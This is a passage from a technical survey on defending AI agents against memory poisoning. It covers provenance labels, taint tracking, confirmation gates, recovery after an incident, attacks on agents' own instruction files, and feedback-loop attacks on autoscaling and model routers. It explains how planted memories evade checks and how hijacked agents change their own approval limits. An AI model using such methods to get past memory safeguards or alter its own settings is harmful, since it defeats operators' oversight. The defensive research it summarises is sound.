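| Filter for surprising text (perplexity) | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61.3% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each write | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
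| Several checks combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all attacks that used a single record but missed many of the others. It may examine one part of a split claim before the other parts exist. A dormant record looks harmless because the situation that makes it harmful hasn't arisen. When the agent retrieved all the parts of a split claim together, they caused the wrong response in 83.6% of cases.

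Favouring reliable sources at retrieval worked better against split claims, probably because the attack fails if any part is missing. It did little against dormant records, which need only one entry. The combined defence checked records at both writing and retrieval, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Gao and colleagues finalised their cases before testing the defences, so an attacker who designed records to pass all the checks might do considerably better.

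### Label where each memory came from

Recording where a memory entry came from, known as its provenance, lets later defences apply rules to it even when its text looks harmless. Gao and colleagues found that false records corrupted behaviour more often when they arrived in tool results or messages from other agents than in user input. This supports stricter rules for entries from tools and other agents.

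Information-flow control is an established way to use such records. As *SPA* (2026) explains, the software labels information and restricts where it can go. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive information from people who shouldn't see it, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy information from influencing actions that require trustworthy input. FIDES, one such design, combines the labels of everything the agent has seen and checks each tool call against the combined label.

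The labels must survive when a session ends. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a financial forecast from an attacker's document on day one and uses it in a report on day four. Its tracking software, NeuroTaint, saves a record of where the forecast came from with the agent's state and reloads that record in the later session. Without it, the forecast would look like something the agent already knew.

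Labels must also pass to any memory that the model derives from labelled text. If the purchasing assistant summarises an employee's request and a supplier's page in one note, the note should count as untrusted. Otherwise, the supplier's claim would become a trusted memory. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps the untrusted label on derived entries across sessions. It also protects the labels cryptographically, because anyone with write access to the store might otherwise mark a false entry as trusted.

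The software has to assign these labels, because models can lose track of sources. Any loss of useful memory comes from the rules that use the labels, not from the labelling itself, particularly if a single untrusted source makes a whole summary untrusted. Keeping statements from different sources in separate entries would limit that loss.

### Screen what the agent reads back

Screening at retrieval gives the system another chance to stop a false memory, when the task it might affect is known. AM-Sentry's optional retrieval screen uses a language model to remove memories that are irrelevant to the request or contradict trusted information, as well as instructions from untrusted sources and claims from outsiders that the model can't verify.

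The screen, combined with the strictest rule for saving, reduced average attack success to below 12% with three of the four models. With Llama, the fourth, average attack success was 20%, even though most of the attacks had entered memory. The screen adds a model call when the agent uses its memory, and it can remove useful entries that the judge fails to identify as relevant.

Screening memories at retrieval adds little if it repeats the check made when they were written. The system built by Sunil and colleagues reused its original trust scores at retrieval, lowering them as entries aged. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.5, this screen would have removed none of the 82 memories that Gemini had accepted, because all of them had started with a perfect score. Lowering the scores faster would eventually remove the false entries, but also old, true ones.

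Another approach, used by A-MemGuard (2025), compares related memories and flags as suspect those that lead to unusual reasoning. Torres and colleagues argue that this does not suit stores of separate facts, which offer no lines of reasoning to compare. Planted records that support each other, like those in *MemMorph*, could also create a false consensus.

### Block actions that rest on untrusted memories

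The most restrictive defence lets the agent read a suspicious memory but limits what it can do afterwards. Das and colleagues applied four rules of this kind to their email assistant:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads from an untrusted source or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every memory saved in a tainted session permanently carries a tainted label.
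4. The software blocks all tools that send data out of the system during a tainted session.

No series of hostile emails can cause the assistant to send data in a session that has retrieved a tainted memory. The assistant can save the planted memory only after it has read the hostile email, so the memory carries the tainted label. Any later session that retrieves it becomes tainted, and the software then blocks sending. The proof of this guarantee does not depend on how the attacker words the email or how the model responds.

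The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls only the content of incoming emails and can't change the labels. The software must also correctly identify every untrusted source and every tool that can send data. If the list of these tools omitted web search, for example, the agent could leak data in a search query. The guarantee doesn't cover false advice to the user, and it would cover a bad purchase only if the operator added the ordering tool to the blocked list.

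With this policy, the attack failed in every test. With Gemini and the searchable store, average success on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 71%, because two of the seven kinds of task failed completely. Both involved replying to an email after reading the inbox. The policy would disrupt the purchasing assistant more, since it normally reads suppliers' pages before placing an order. If the policy covered the ordering tool, it would block nearly every purchase unless a person intervened.

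The "tainted" label can also spread. If a tenth of stored entries are tainted and the agent retrieves eight at random, the chance that at least one is tainted is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Everything saved in a session that retrieves a tainted entry becomes tainted, including the user's own statements, so the tainted share grows. An attacker could speed this up by sending many harmless-looking emails, until the agent could rarely send anything. An operator could slow the spread by keeping outside content in a separate store and searching it only when the task requires it.

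### Confirm exact values

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checks individual values instead of blocking whole sessions. The main agent cannot read untrusted memories directly. A separate model with no tools searches them, and the main agent receives only a reference to each result. Before the main agent can read the text or use it in a sensitive tool, a person, a checking model or both must approve it. This confirmation gate shows them the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

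The researchers proved two guarantees and checked them by computer, for the version with a single user:

- **Action integrity.** Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the gate approved for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs with the same starting state, user input, random choices and timing but different untrusted content. If the displays and decisions are the same in both runs, the agent takes the same steps, makes the same tool calls and gives the same replies.

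Reasoning integrity means that text hidden in memory can't influence the agent unless what the system displays or what the gate decides also changes. Reasoning integrity and action integrity both assume that the software labels content by its true source (so text filled in by a link must not count as typed by the user), that stored entries can't change and that the gate displays values faithfully. Action integrity also assumes that approving a value authorises its use with the named tool.

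Neither guarantee ensures that an approved value is correct. If an employee approves a false bank account for a supplier, the system will treat the account as trusted. The approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the task, time or position in the tool call. A payment tool could therefore receive an account number that an employee approved for one supplier when it is paying another. An operator could prevent this by having the payment software check that the account belongs to the supplier named on the order.

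Jiang and colleagues observed no successful Trojan Hippo attacks, whether the agent's own model or a small separate model checked the values. However, when a model operates the gate, the guarantees depend on its judgment, which can be wrong. An operator could let a model approve low-risk values and require a person to approve new bank accounts and delivery addresses. This would reduce interruptions, and people who must approve every retrieved fact may stop reading them.

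Keeping untrusted content out of planning can also limit what an agent can do. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. CaMeL, an earlier design that plans separately from reading outside content, completed none of them. PerMIT lets the agent revise its plan after the gate approves new information, so it should be more useful for such tasks.

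The system can also reuse approvals across a community. Each identity can endorse an entry once, and after enough endorsements, other users can use it with the same tool without confirming it again. A valid rejection pauses this process until a panel of later users has voted. In tests with up to 90 agents on τ²-bench, no directly planted instruction reached the shared trusted tier, and the resulting knowledge helped new agents with telecom tasks they had not seen. The mathematical limits on poisoning depend on the attacker controlling only a limited number of identities. A company that shares memories this way therefore needs to control who can create accounts, since an attacker with enough accounts could supply all the endorsements a false entry needs.

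## Find corrupted state and restore a clean version

Some false entries will get past the controls on writing and reading, and the usual response to a security incident does not remove them. Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that after an operator patches the weak component, replaces the passwords and restarts the agent, the agent will read the same poisoned memory and act on it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on persistent memory, found many more methods for detecting corrupt state than for undoing its effects, and no targets for how fast a system should recover or how much recent data it may lose.

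A recovery has six steps:

1. Stop all writes to persistent state, and copy the stores and logs as they are.
2. Find the entry that caused the harm, and when and how it got into the store.
3. Trace every summary, skill, cached result and file that drew on it.
4. Take those items out of use and restore clean versions.
5. Replay the legitimate changes that the restoration removed.
6. Check that the false information has gone and the good information remains.

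The freeze has to cover processes that write in the background, such as compaction and skill updates, or they may copy the false entry during the investigation. Freezing writes doesn't stop the agent from reading the entry, so the operator should also run the agent without its memory until the repair is finished.

### Find the entry that caused the harm

An investigation usually starts from a harmful action, such as an order sent to a false address, and works back to the memory that led to it. In OpenClaw, the agent has to call a tool to look something up in memory, so the log of tool calls records the lookup. In Hermes, the surrounding software puts memories into the context automatically, so that log has no record of it.

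Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured this difference with planted rules that make an agent send data to an attacker. In all 289 successful attacks where the agent could get the attacker's address only through a memory tool, the log showed a lookup before the data left. No single group of tests was large enough to show that exceptions occur in fewer than 10% of cases. In a direct comparison using GPT-4.1, the log showed a lookup before the data left in all 39 successful attacks where the agent looked up the memory itself, and in none of the 57 where the software inserted it.

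In an earlier version of the study, Leong recommended using the pattern as a first filter for attacks, followed by a check on who receives the message, but later withdrew this advice because harmless work produces the same pattern. An agent that looks up a customer's address and then sends a legitimate email makes the same sequence of calls as an agent under attack. In tests with 13 models, the filter flagged between 25% and 58% of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4% of the flagged sessions would be real attacks. The check on recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%.

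The log is more useful to an investigator who already knows that an action was harmful, because it narrows the search to the memories the agent had looked up. When the software retrieves memories automatically, operators can get the same evidence by having it log each memory it inserts. Leong notes that standard logging conventions already provide for such records.

A lookup before an action doesn't prove that the memory caused it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, test this by removing one retrieved memory at a time and running the harmful task again:

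influence of a memory = harm in the original run − harm in the run without it

If the purchasing assistant had retrieved eight memories before a bad order, eight reruns with simulated tools would cost about a dollar. An example in *DriftGuard* (2026) illustrates why the reruns are worth doing. One memory looks suspicious and another looks normal, but only neutralising the normal-looking one changes the harmful payment.

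MemAudit also scores how far each memory contradicts similar ones, and deletes the entries with the highest combined score. Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA attacks with three models and two kinds of task. Before the deletions, attacks succeeded between 50% and 83% of the time. Afterwards, the success rate was zero in five of the six combinations of model and task, and 10% in the other. Deleting the same number of entries at random, or by simpler rules, left the rate between 49% and 87%. Removing one memory at a time can fail when several planted records support each other, as in *MemMorph*, because those that remain may still cause the harm. An investigator who suspects this should remove related records in groups.

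The next task is to find how the entry got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst who knew that a research agent had read a poisoned document but not which part of the program had loaded it. The agent's log recorded plans and web addresses but not individual function calls, so 1,518 calls in the source code remained candidates. The paper's tool, Origin, identified the correct call in each of eight test incidents, but it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps. In an agent like the purchasing assistant, the model chooses the next step, so the software needs to record each entry's source when saving it.

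### Why deleting the entry is not enough

By the time an operator finds a false entry, the agent may have copied it elsewhere. An agent that follows a planted rule may save a record of what it did, and that record later looks like a precedent.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested agents with five memory systems by planting one instruction in one tool result and then giving the agents a series of ordinary tasks. When a later session retrieved poisoned text, they checked whether it came from the original entries or from derived entries, which the agent had written or changed since. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one derived entry. The range was 37% to 63% when the researchers had optimised the planted text for each memory system. In every session that retrieved a derived entry, deleting only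 the original would have left poisoned text in the agent's context.

The problem also arises without an attacker, whenever a source turns out to be wrong or out of date. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting or correcting sources, or changing the tools those sources described. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items, such as summaries, cached results and skills, remained available to the agent.

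Marking an entry as invalid may not stop a system from using it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default. Searches could return the revoked policy above the new one, and agents then acted on it. An operator should therefore move a suspect entry out of the searchable store and keep a copy as evidence.

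### What provenance saves

Suppose a supplier's page plants a false entry in the purchasing assistant's memory just after the nightly snapshot, and an employee notices nine days later. The assistant makes 40 legitimate writes a day, so restoring the last clean snapshot would discard 9 × 40 = 360 of them. If the entry had arrived just before the next snapshot and still gone unnoticed for nine days, restoring would discard almost 400. If the company kept only a week of snapshots, none of them would be clean.

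Suppose the provenance records show that 18 of the 360 writes drew on the false entry, directly or through something derived from it. One of the 18 is a session summary, and ten of the others were derived from that summary.

| Method | Legitimate writes lost | Affected writes still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the planted entry | 0 | 18 |
| Restore the last clean snapshot | 360 | 0 |
| Withdraw everything derived from the entry | 18 | 0 |
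| Withdraw everything derived and rebuild 4 of the 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Withdraw, but with no record linking the entry to the summary | 7 | 11 |

Provenance reduces the loss from 360 writes to 18, even if the company can rebuild none of them. The last row shows how much depends on complete records, because one missing link hides everything further down the chain. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in their own repair system, which left no affected items in use when the records were complete. With 1% of the links removed, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did.

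Their system first withdraws every derived item. It then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, starting with the items that others depend on. An item returns to use only after it passes tests. After deletions, the system returned 22% of the items it considered for repair on ToolBench and only 5% on MemoryArena, a benchmark of long tasks that rely on memory. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 25% and 5.5%, because many items can't exist without the deleted source. The table's figure of four rebuilt writes is based on the ToolBench rate.

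In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar compared a full rollback with a targeted repair in simulated tasks with a small text-only agent. Both removed the attack and kept 75% of the useful facts tested, whereas methods that only deleted state kept none. When the agent stored separate memories, the full rollback used 17 model calls after detection and the targeted repair used 9, compared with 8 in runs with no recovery. When the agent kept a rolling summary, the software could not safely rerun only the affected writes, so it did a full rollback every time. This gives companies that expect to need repairs another reason to store facts as separate entries. An investigator has to find the bad source before using Uyar's method.

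*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) repairs a running session by returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the task from there. If the bad text arrived at step τ of T, the software has to redo T − τ + 1 steps, so a bad page read at step five of six means redoing two steps. In tests on three small open models, this recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens than a full restart. Replaying a task can also repeat its effects, such as an order for forty chairs, so the method runs tools that have such effects in a shadow mode during replay.

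Some effects lie outside the memory store. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from a conversation does not undo file writes or messages already sent. The operator of the purchasing assistant would need to list the orders and payments that relied on the affected entries and correct them one by one. The model server may also keep its calculations for text the operator has removed. In tests across seven families of open models, this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. The problem arises when a session continues after the work is cancelled, so starting a new server session after the repair should avoid it.

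### Check the repair

A repair can fail by leaving false information in place or by deleting good information along with the false. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *MemSecBench*, running 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. After a successful poisoning, they gave the agent a neutral request to repair its memory, without identifying the bad entry. Promptfoo's catalogue lists this study as *Persistent Agent Memory Poisoning and Incomplete Repair*.

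On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false information in 86.3% of poisoned cases and kept all the required good memories in 62.5%. They did both in only 56.1%. An operator who checked only for the false information would have counted about 30% of cases as repaired even though the agent had lost at least one required memory.

Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw achieved both goals in 93% of cases and Hermes in 24%. Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case once per combination and had a language model judge the results. The judge agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. The experiment tested how well an agent cleans up when given a vague request, so an operator who has already traced the affected entries should do better.

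*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, scores recovery on three measures, each between 0 and 1:

recovery = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to the poison returning

Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. A set of content detectors scored 0.036 because the planted memories read like ordinary facts. No automatic method that left the rest of the store intact could remove a false instruction embedded in a true memory from a trusted source. The proposed tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

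For the purchasing assistant, the operator should repeat the order that revealed the problem, ask the assistant for several facts it should remember, and repeat both tests after the next compaction. The operator should also test rebuilt skills on real tasks and check their format. Zhao and colleagues found that format checks alone wrongly passed 88.6% of outdated items and task tests alone wrongly passed 29.8%, while using both caught all of them.

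### Attacks on the agent's own instructions and settings

Many agents that run on a user's own computer keep their instructions and settings in ordinary files, next to their memory. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these files self-state, because changing them changes how the agent later behaves. The examples below come from the paper's test agent, which is modelled on OpenClaw.

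| Kind of file | What it controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's persona, its assumptions about the user, its rules and its use of tools | SOUL.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md, TOOLS.md |
| Memory | Lasting facts and notes on sessions or topics | MEMORY.md, files in the memory folder |
| Configuration | Settings and scheduled actions | openclaw.json, HEARTBEAT.md |

An attacker who has taken control of the agent through injected text can make it change, add to or delete these files, or make them unreadable. An edit as small as one extra digit could let the purchasing assistant place orders of up to $5,000 without asking for approval, instead of $500. At the operating-system level, the edit is a permitted change by the usual program to a file it often updates, so a rule based only on the program, file and operation can't distinguish the attack from a legitimate update.

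The researchers first tried to prevent changes to MEMORY.md. Making the file read-only stopped direct edits, but the agent could still delete it, replace it or restore its own write permission. Making the administrator the file's owner stopped the agent from restoring that permission, but not from deleting or replacing the file. Three stronger controls, including the Linux security tools AppArmor and Landlock, blocked all six operations tested, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

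Chen, Denis and colleagues then tested nine detectors on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs, 32 of which changed one of the agent's own files. The table shows six of them. Some detectors could not assess every attack or run.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught, of those assessed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | File changes that match a rule | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
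| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of a write | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Several features of a write | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised false alarms on all 32 ordinary runs that changed a file and no others, so it could not distinguish attacks from ordinary changes. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could assess only attacks that wrote new content, and it caught 15 of all 55 attacks. Tracing identified the changed file and the responsible program in all 21 attacks examined, and did so equally well in 21 matching clean runs. An investigator can use it to learn what changed and when, but needs other evidence to judge whether the change was malicious.

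Chen, Denis and colleagues suggest treating updates to these files as a separate security decision. For example, the agent could send each proposed change to a trusted program, the only one allowed to write to the files. The purchasing assistant could then save notes freely, while any change to its approval limit needed a manager's approval.

Backups that the agent's account could not reach restored the files reliably, including in eight further attacks with different kinds of files and changes. An attack that also destroyed the backups left nothing to restore when the agent could write to them, so copies kept in the agent's own folder are not enough.

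The researchers measured how much a rollback would discard by counting how many of these files or groups of files changed in 236 ordinary sessions. The average was about one per session, ranging from 0.15 in coding work to 2.09 in system operations. Multiplying these averages by the number of sessions since the last clean backup would overcount the changed files, because many sessions change the same file. Counting files can also understate the loss. The purchasing assistant's 360 writes might all be in a single memory file, and restoring an old copy would discard them all.

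## Find the feedback loops that an outsider can drive

An attacker who can edit the purchasing assistant's files can change its approval limit directly. An outsider who can't reach the files may still change a setting if the system adjusts it in response to something the outsider can influence. The adjustment rule works as designed, but the setting ends up wrong.

### Measurement, decision rule, action and delay

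A feedback loop can amplify or dampen a system's behaviour, as Hammond and colleagues explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). A loop that adjusts a setting has four parts.

| Part | The purchasing assistant's order checks | Servers that run a model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Mismatched invoices in the past hour | How busy the servers are |
| Decision rule | Strict checks at five or more, normal checks below five | Add servers above a certain load, remove them below it |
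| Action | A person reviews every order | Servers start or stop |
| Delay | An hour before an old invoice leaves the count | Minutes to start a server, and a waiting period before stopping it |

Because of the threshold, a few extra mismatched invoices can cause a large change. If three invoices are mismatched in a normal hour, two more are enough to make the checks strict. An outsider who sent two slightly wrong invoices every other hour would keep the checks strict half the time and delay legitimate orders. This would take 24 invoices a day, each of which would look like a clerical error.

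The delay determines how long the setting stays wrong after each change in conditions. Suppose the system takes u minutes to respond to a rise in demand and d minutes to respond to a fall, and demand rises and falls once every T minutes. If each busy and quiet spell lasts long enough for the system to respond, then:

share of time in the wrong setting = (u + d) / T

With u = 2 and d = 10, a service that has one busy period a day is in the wrong setting for 12 of the day's 1,440 minutes, less than 1% of the time. Engineers could therefore run the rule on ordinary traffic for years without noticing a problem. But if an outsider causes a busy period every 12 minutes, the setting is wrong all the time.

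### A two-minute burst and ten idle minutes

Autoscaling software adds servers when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Suppose the company runs its own model on four servers that it rents for $3 an hour each. An outsider sends enough requests to raise demand to twelve servers' worth, and stops after two minutes.

- **Minute 0.** The software orders eight more servers, and the company starts paying for them. Until they are ready, the four existing servers face three times their normal work.
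- **Minute 2.** The new servers are ready, but the burst has ended.
- **Minute 12.** The software removes the new servers after ten idle minutes.

The eight servers cost $4.80 and never handled a request. If the outsider repeats the burst as soon as the servers are gone, the costs over a day are as follows.

| | Hours of attack traffic | Time with slow service | Daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | None | $288 |
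| Constant attack | 24 | 2 minutes | $864 |
| Two-minute burst every 12 minutes | 4 | 4 hours | $864 |

The bursts triple the bill with a sixth of the traffic that a constant attack needs to do the same. They also harm users more, because the extra servers are never ready when demand is high. Averaged over the day, the attack adds only enough work for 1.3 servers, so an operator who looks at daily averages may not see why the company is paying for eight.

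In the example, the software reacts immediately. Real autoscalers usually wait a minute or so to confirm that demand has risen, so the outsider needs a longer burst.

### Questions that find these loops

A defender can start by listing every setting that changes without a person's decision. The list might include the number of servers, the model that answers a request, the strictness of a check, a limit on requests and the choice of data for the next round of training. For each setting, the defender should then ask:

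1. What does the rule measure, and which outsiders can change that number?
2. How far is the normal level from the threshold, and what would it cost an outsider to make up the difference?
3. How long does the system take to respond, and how long does the new setting last after the cause has gone?
4. What goes wrong during those delays, and who pays for it?
5. Can an outsider tell which setting is in force? Response times and requests for extra approval often reveal it.
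6. Does the new setting change what this rule or another one measures? If strict checks delay payment and suppliers then send their invoices again, the duplicates may count as mismatches and keep the checks strict.

The answers to the second and third questions give the size and timing of the smallest push that could cause swings. The defender can apply that push to a test copy of the system and record how often the setting changes, what it costs and how long users wait. The defender can also check logs of past changes, because a setting that already reverses many times a day under ordinary traffic probably needs only a small push.

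### Earlier attacks on networks, grids and clouds

Researchers first studied this kind of attack on the internet's Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which slows a sender down when data gets lost. After heavy losses, the sender pauses before trying again, for a recommended minimum of one second. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, timed short bursts of traffic to fill the link just as the sender resumed, which forced it to pause again. In their model, if the bursts come T seconds apart and T is at least one, the connection keeps at most (T − 1)/T of its normal speed, which is zero when T is one and half when T is two.

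In a test over a long-distance network, bursts lasting a tenth of a second cut a connection's speed from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits per second, although the attack traffic averaged only 0.9. More attack traffic does not always do more harm. According to the same model, bursts 0.7 seconds apart would leave the connection with about 29% of its speed, because the sender has time to resume between them.

Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta, in *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources*, extended the idea to adaptive systems in general. RoQ stands for reduction of quality. The attacker disturbs the system, lets it settle and disturbs it again, so that it spends much of its time adjusting and works inefficiently. They measured such attacks by their potency:

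potency = damage / cost^(1/Ω)

A higher Ω means the attacker cares less about the resources an attack uses. When Ω is 1, potency is the damage per unit of resources used. In one internet experiment, 0.45 megabits per second of attack traffic cut the combined speed of six connections from 8.45 to 4.47 megabits per second, a potency of almost 9.

On longer connections, the best RoQ attack reached a potency of almost 12, compared with 4.3 for bursts timed as Kuzmanovic and Knightly had described. The timed bursts did more total damage but used more than four times as much traffic. An attacker would prefer the RoQ attack to stay unnoticed and the timed bursts to stop the service.

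In a power grid, an attacker can switch demand on and off so that the generators have to keep adjusting. Alanazi, Kim and Cotilla-Sanchez (2021), in *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids*, simulated an attacker who had taken over some customers' smart meters. In one test grid, switching 7% of the demand led to the loss of 33% of the total, and in a model of the Polish grid, switching 3% caused a complete blackout. The attacker also had to observe the flow on some power lines, so this attack needs much more access than sending requests to a website does.

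*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who instead creates the power demand with rented machines. Training an AI model can alternate between heavy computing and waiting for data, so its power use rises and falls. Someone who rented many machines under false names could make their power use rise and fall together, while each job looked like ordinary, inefficient training.

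The researchers found that a graphics processor could follow a commanded pattern of up to about five swings a second. With permission, they then used ordinary processors to switch part of a large supercomputer's load once a second. The voltage at a laboratory about a kilometre away swung by only 0.2 volts. The evidence of serious damage comes from simulations. In the simulated grid, one of a generator's stabilising controls reached its limit when demand swung by about 5 megawatts, and another did so at about 70 megawatts. The swings grew larger once the controls reached their limits.

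Swings of this kind don't prove that there is an attacker. In the researchers' model of a data centre, demand swung by 12% when training was spread over many jobs with different rhythms. When three large jobs with slightly different rhythms made up 40% of demand, their rhythms repeatedly aligned without any coordination, and demand swung by 29%.

### The Yo-Yo attack on autoscaling

*DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) applied the idea to rented servers and called it the Yo-Yo attack. Cloud companies had recommended autoscaling as a defence against floods of false requests, assuming that the victim would pay more but the service would stay fast. The Yo-Yo attack raises the victim's bill and also slows the service, as in the worked example.

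The attacker needs to know roughly when the extra servers start and stop. *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (Cohen Gadol, 2016) showed on Amazon's cloud that an attacker can work this out from response times. The thesis also describes two variants of the attack. In the first, each burst ends just before the software would add servers, so users get slow service and the bill doesn't rise. In the second, bursts come often enough to stop the software from removing servers, so the bill stays high and users notice little after the first burst. A defender who watches only the bill or only the speed could therefore miss one of the variants.

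Ben David and Bremler-Barr, in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, measured the attack on Google's version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications in containers. Containers are lightweight packages of software that start in seconds, but the rented machines they run on took about two minutes to start and stayed on for ten minutes after their last container had stopped.

The test application was a simple web server that did a lot of computing for each request, and it started on four machines. The researchers added twenty times the normal traffic for ten minutes, stopped for twenty minutes and repeated the cycle. The bursts raised the number of machines to 32. The table compares this attack with constant traffic of the same strength, and with bursts against an application that ran directly on rented machines without containers.

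| | Constant attack, containers | Bursts, containers | Bursts, no containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack traffic, compared with normal traffic | 20 times | 6.7 times | 6.7 times |
| Average number of extra machines, compared with the normal number | 7 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| Average extra response time, compared with the normal time | 0.75 times | 1.15 times | 1.66 times |

The bursts used a third of the traffic but caused about 70% of the extra machine cost and slowed the service more. Containers reduced the delays but not the cost. Most of the timings were default settings that an attacker could look up, and the customer could not change the timings for machines.

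Ben David and Bremler-Barr also trained a detector that recognised the attack with about 94% accuracy in simulated traffic. It needed data from at least three cycles, which took an hour and a half in the main experiment. They had no data from real businesses, so its accuracy on real traffic is unknown.

### Which AI systems have these loops

The table separates what researchers have demonstrated on AI systems from what follows only by analogy with networks, clouds and markets.

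| System | What an outsider can influence | Demonstrated on AI systems | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaled model serving | The amount of work waiting | Slow starts and wasteful scaling under ordinary traffic | A Yo-Yo attack |
| Routers that choose between models | The wording of requests | Requests sent to the wrong model | Repeated switching, or biased retraining |
| Planners that adjust security settings | The traffic and signals that the planner observes | Attacks on a small prototype | The effect on large deployments |
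| Systems that learn from use | Feedback and example conversations | A lasting change in one direction | Repeated swings |
| Groups of interacting agents | Messages and shared signals | One agent shifting a group's answer | A runaway loop like a market crash |

**Autoscaled model serving.** Language model servers have the delay that a Yo-Yo attack needs. *Hierarchical Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving with Chiron* (2025) reports that new copies of a model take significant time to start because the models are large. When the autoscaling software responded immediately to every change in demand, it started and stopped copies repeatedly and the servers got less work done.

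Forecasts of demand help with ordinary traffic, and *SageServe* (2025) used them to cut the processor time wasted on starting new copies by about 70%. But an attacker can strike when the forecast is low. In a test with sudden bursts of up to eight times the normal load, the versions that kept to the forecast did not add enough capacity. Another version, which could exceed the forecast when traffic reached five times the predicted level, recovered faster. The test included no attacker, but one who knew that threshold could stay just below it.

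An attacker might trigger scaling with only a few requests that have very long inputs or answers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that the number of running copies in a production system followed the amount of token work and not just the number of requests.

The same system has a second loop. When load is low, it keeps most of a user's requests on one server, where it can reuse cached text. When load is high, it spreads them over several servers, and each has to store its own copy. A burst of requests from an outsider could therefore make caching less efficient for other users, but nobody appears to have measured this under attack.

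No one seems to have published an experiment with a Yo-Yo attack on autoscaled model serving. The closest is Wang and colleagues' attack on a model server's memory, but they aimed to keep a fixed set of processors full, not to make an autoscaler add and remove them. When they added realistic traffic from other users, it filled part of the memory and made the attack 40% cheaper. Waiting times also became volatile at busy hours. Operators would have to test their own systems to learn how much a Yo-Yo attack would cost.

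Such swings might also affect the power supply. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026) lists oscillating electrical load among the possible effects of hostile requests to AI services. An attacker would then not need to rent any machines to do what Alexakis and colleagues describe.

**Routers.** A router sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues found short pieces of text that, when added to any request, made routers choose the expensive model. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers and did not make the answers worse. *RerouteGuard* (2026) also describes attacks that send a request to a weaker model or to one with weaker safeguards. These attacks show that an outsider can control the router's decision, but each misdirects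 a single request, and none was tested for repeated switching.

Some routers also adjust their choice of model during a conversation. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes one that checks each new message for signs of dissatisfaction and can move the conversation to a stronger model. Its detector classified messages with 98.8% accuracy, but that does not protect against a user who complains on purpose. If the router also returns satisfied users to the cheaper model, a user who alternated between complaints and praise might make it switch back and forth. Each switch could then force a model to read the whole conversation again without a cache discount, though the paper does not test this attack.

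**Planners that adjust security settings.** The purchasing assistant's checking rule is one example. *Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack policy oscillation. The attacker alternates between two kinds of behaviour to keep the planner close to a decision boundary, and after each change the security policy briefly fails to match the traffic. The paper's prototype uses a cooldown to limit the switching, and it provides the most direct test of an oscillation attack on an AI-assisted system.

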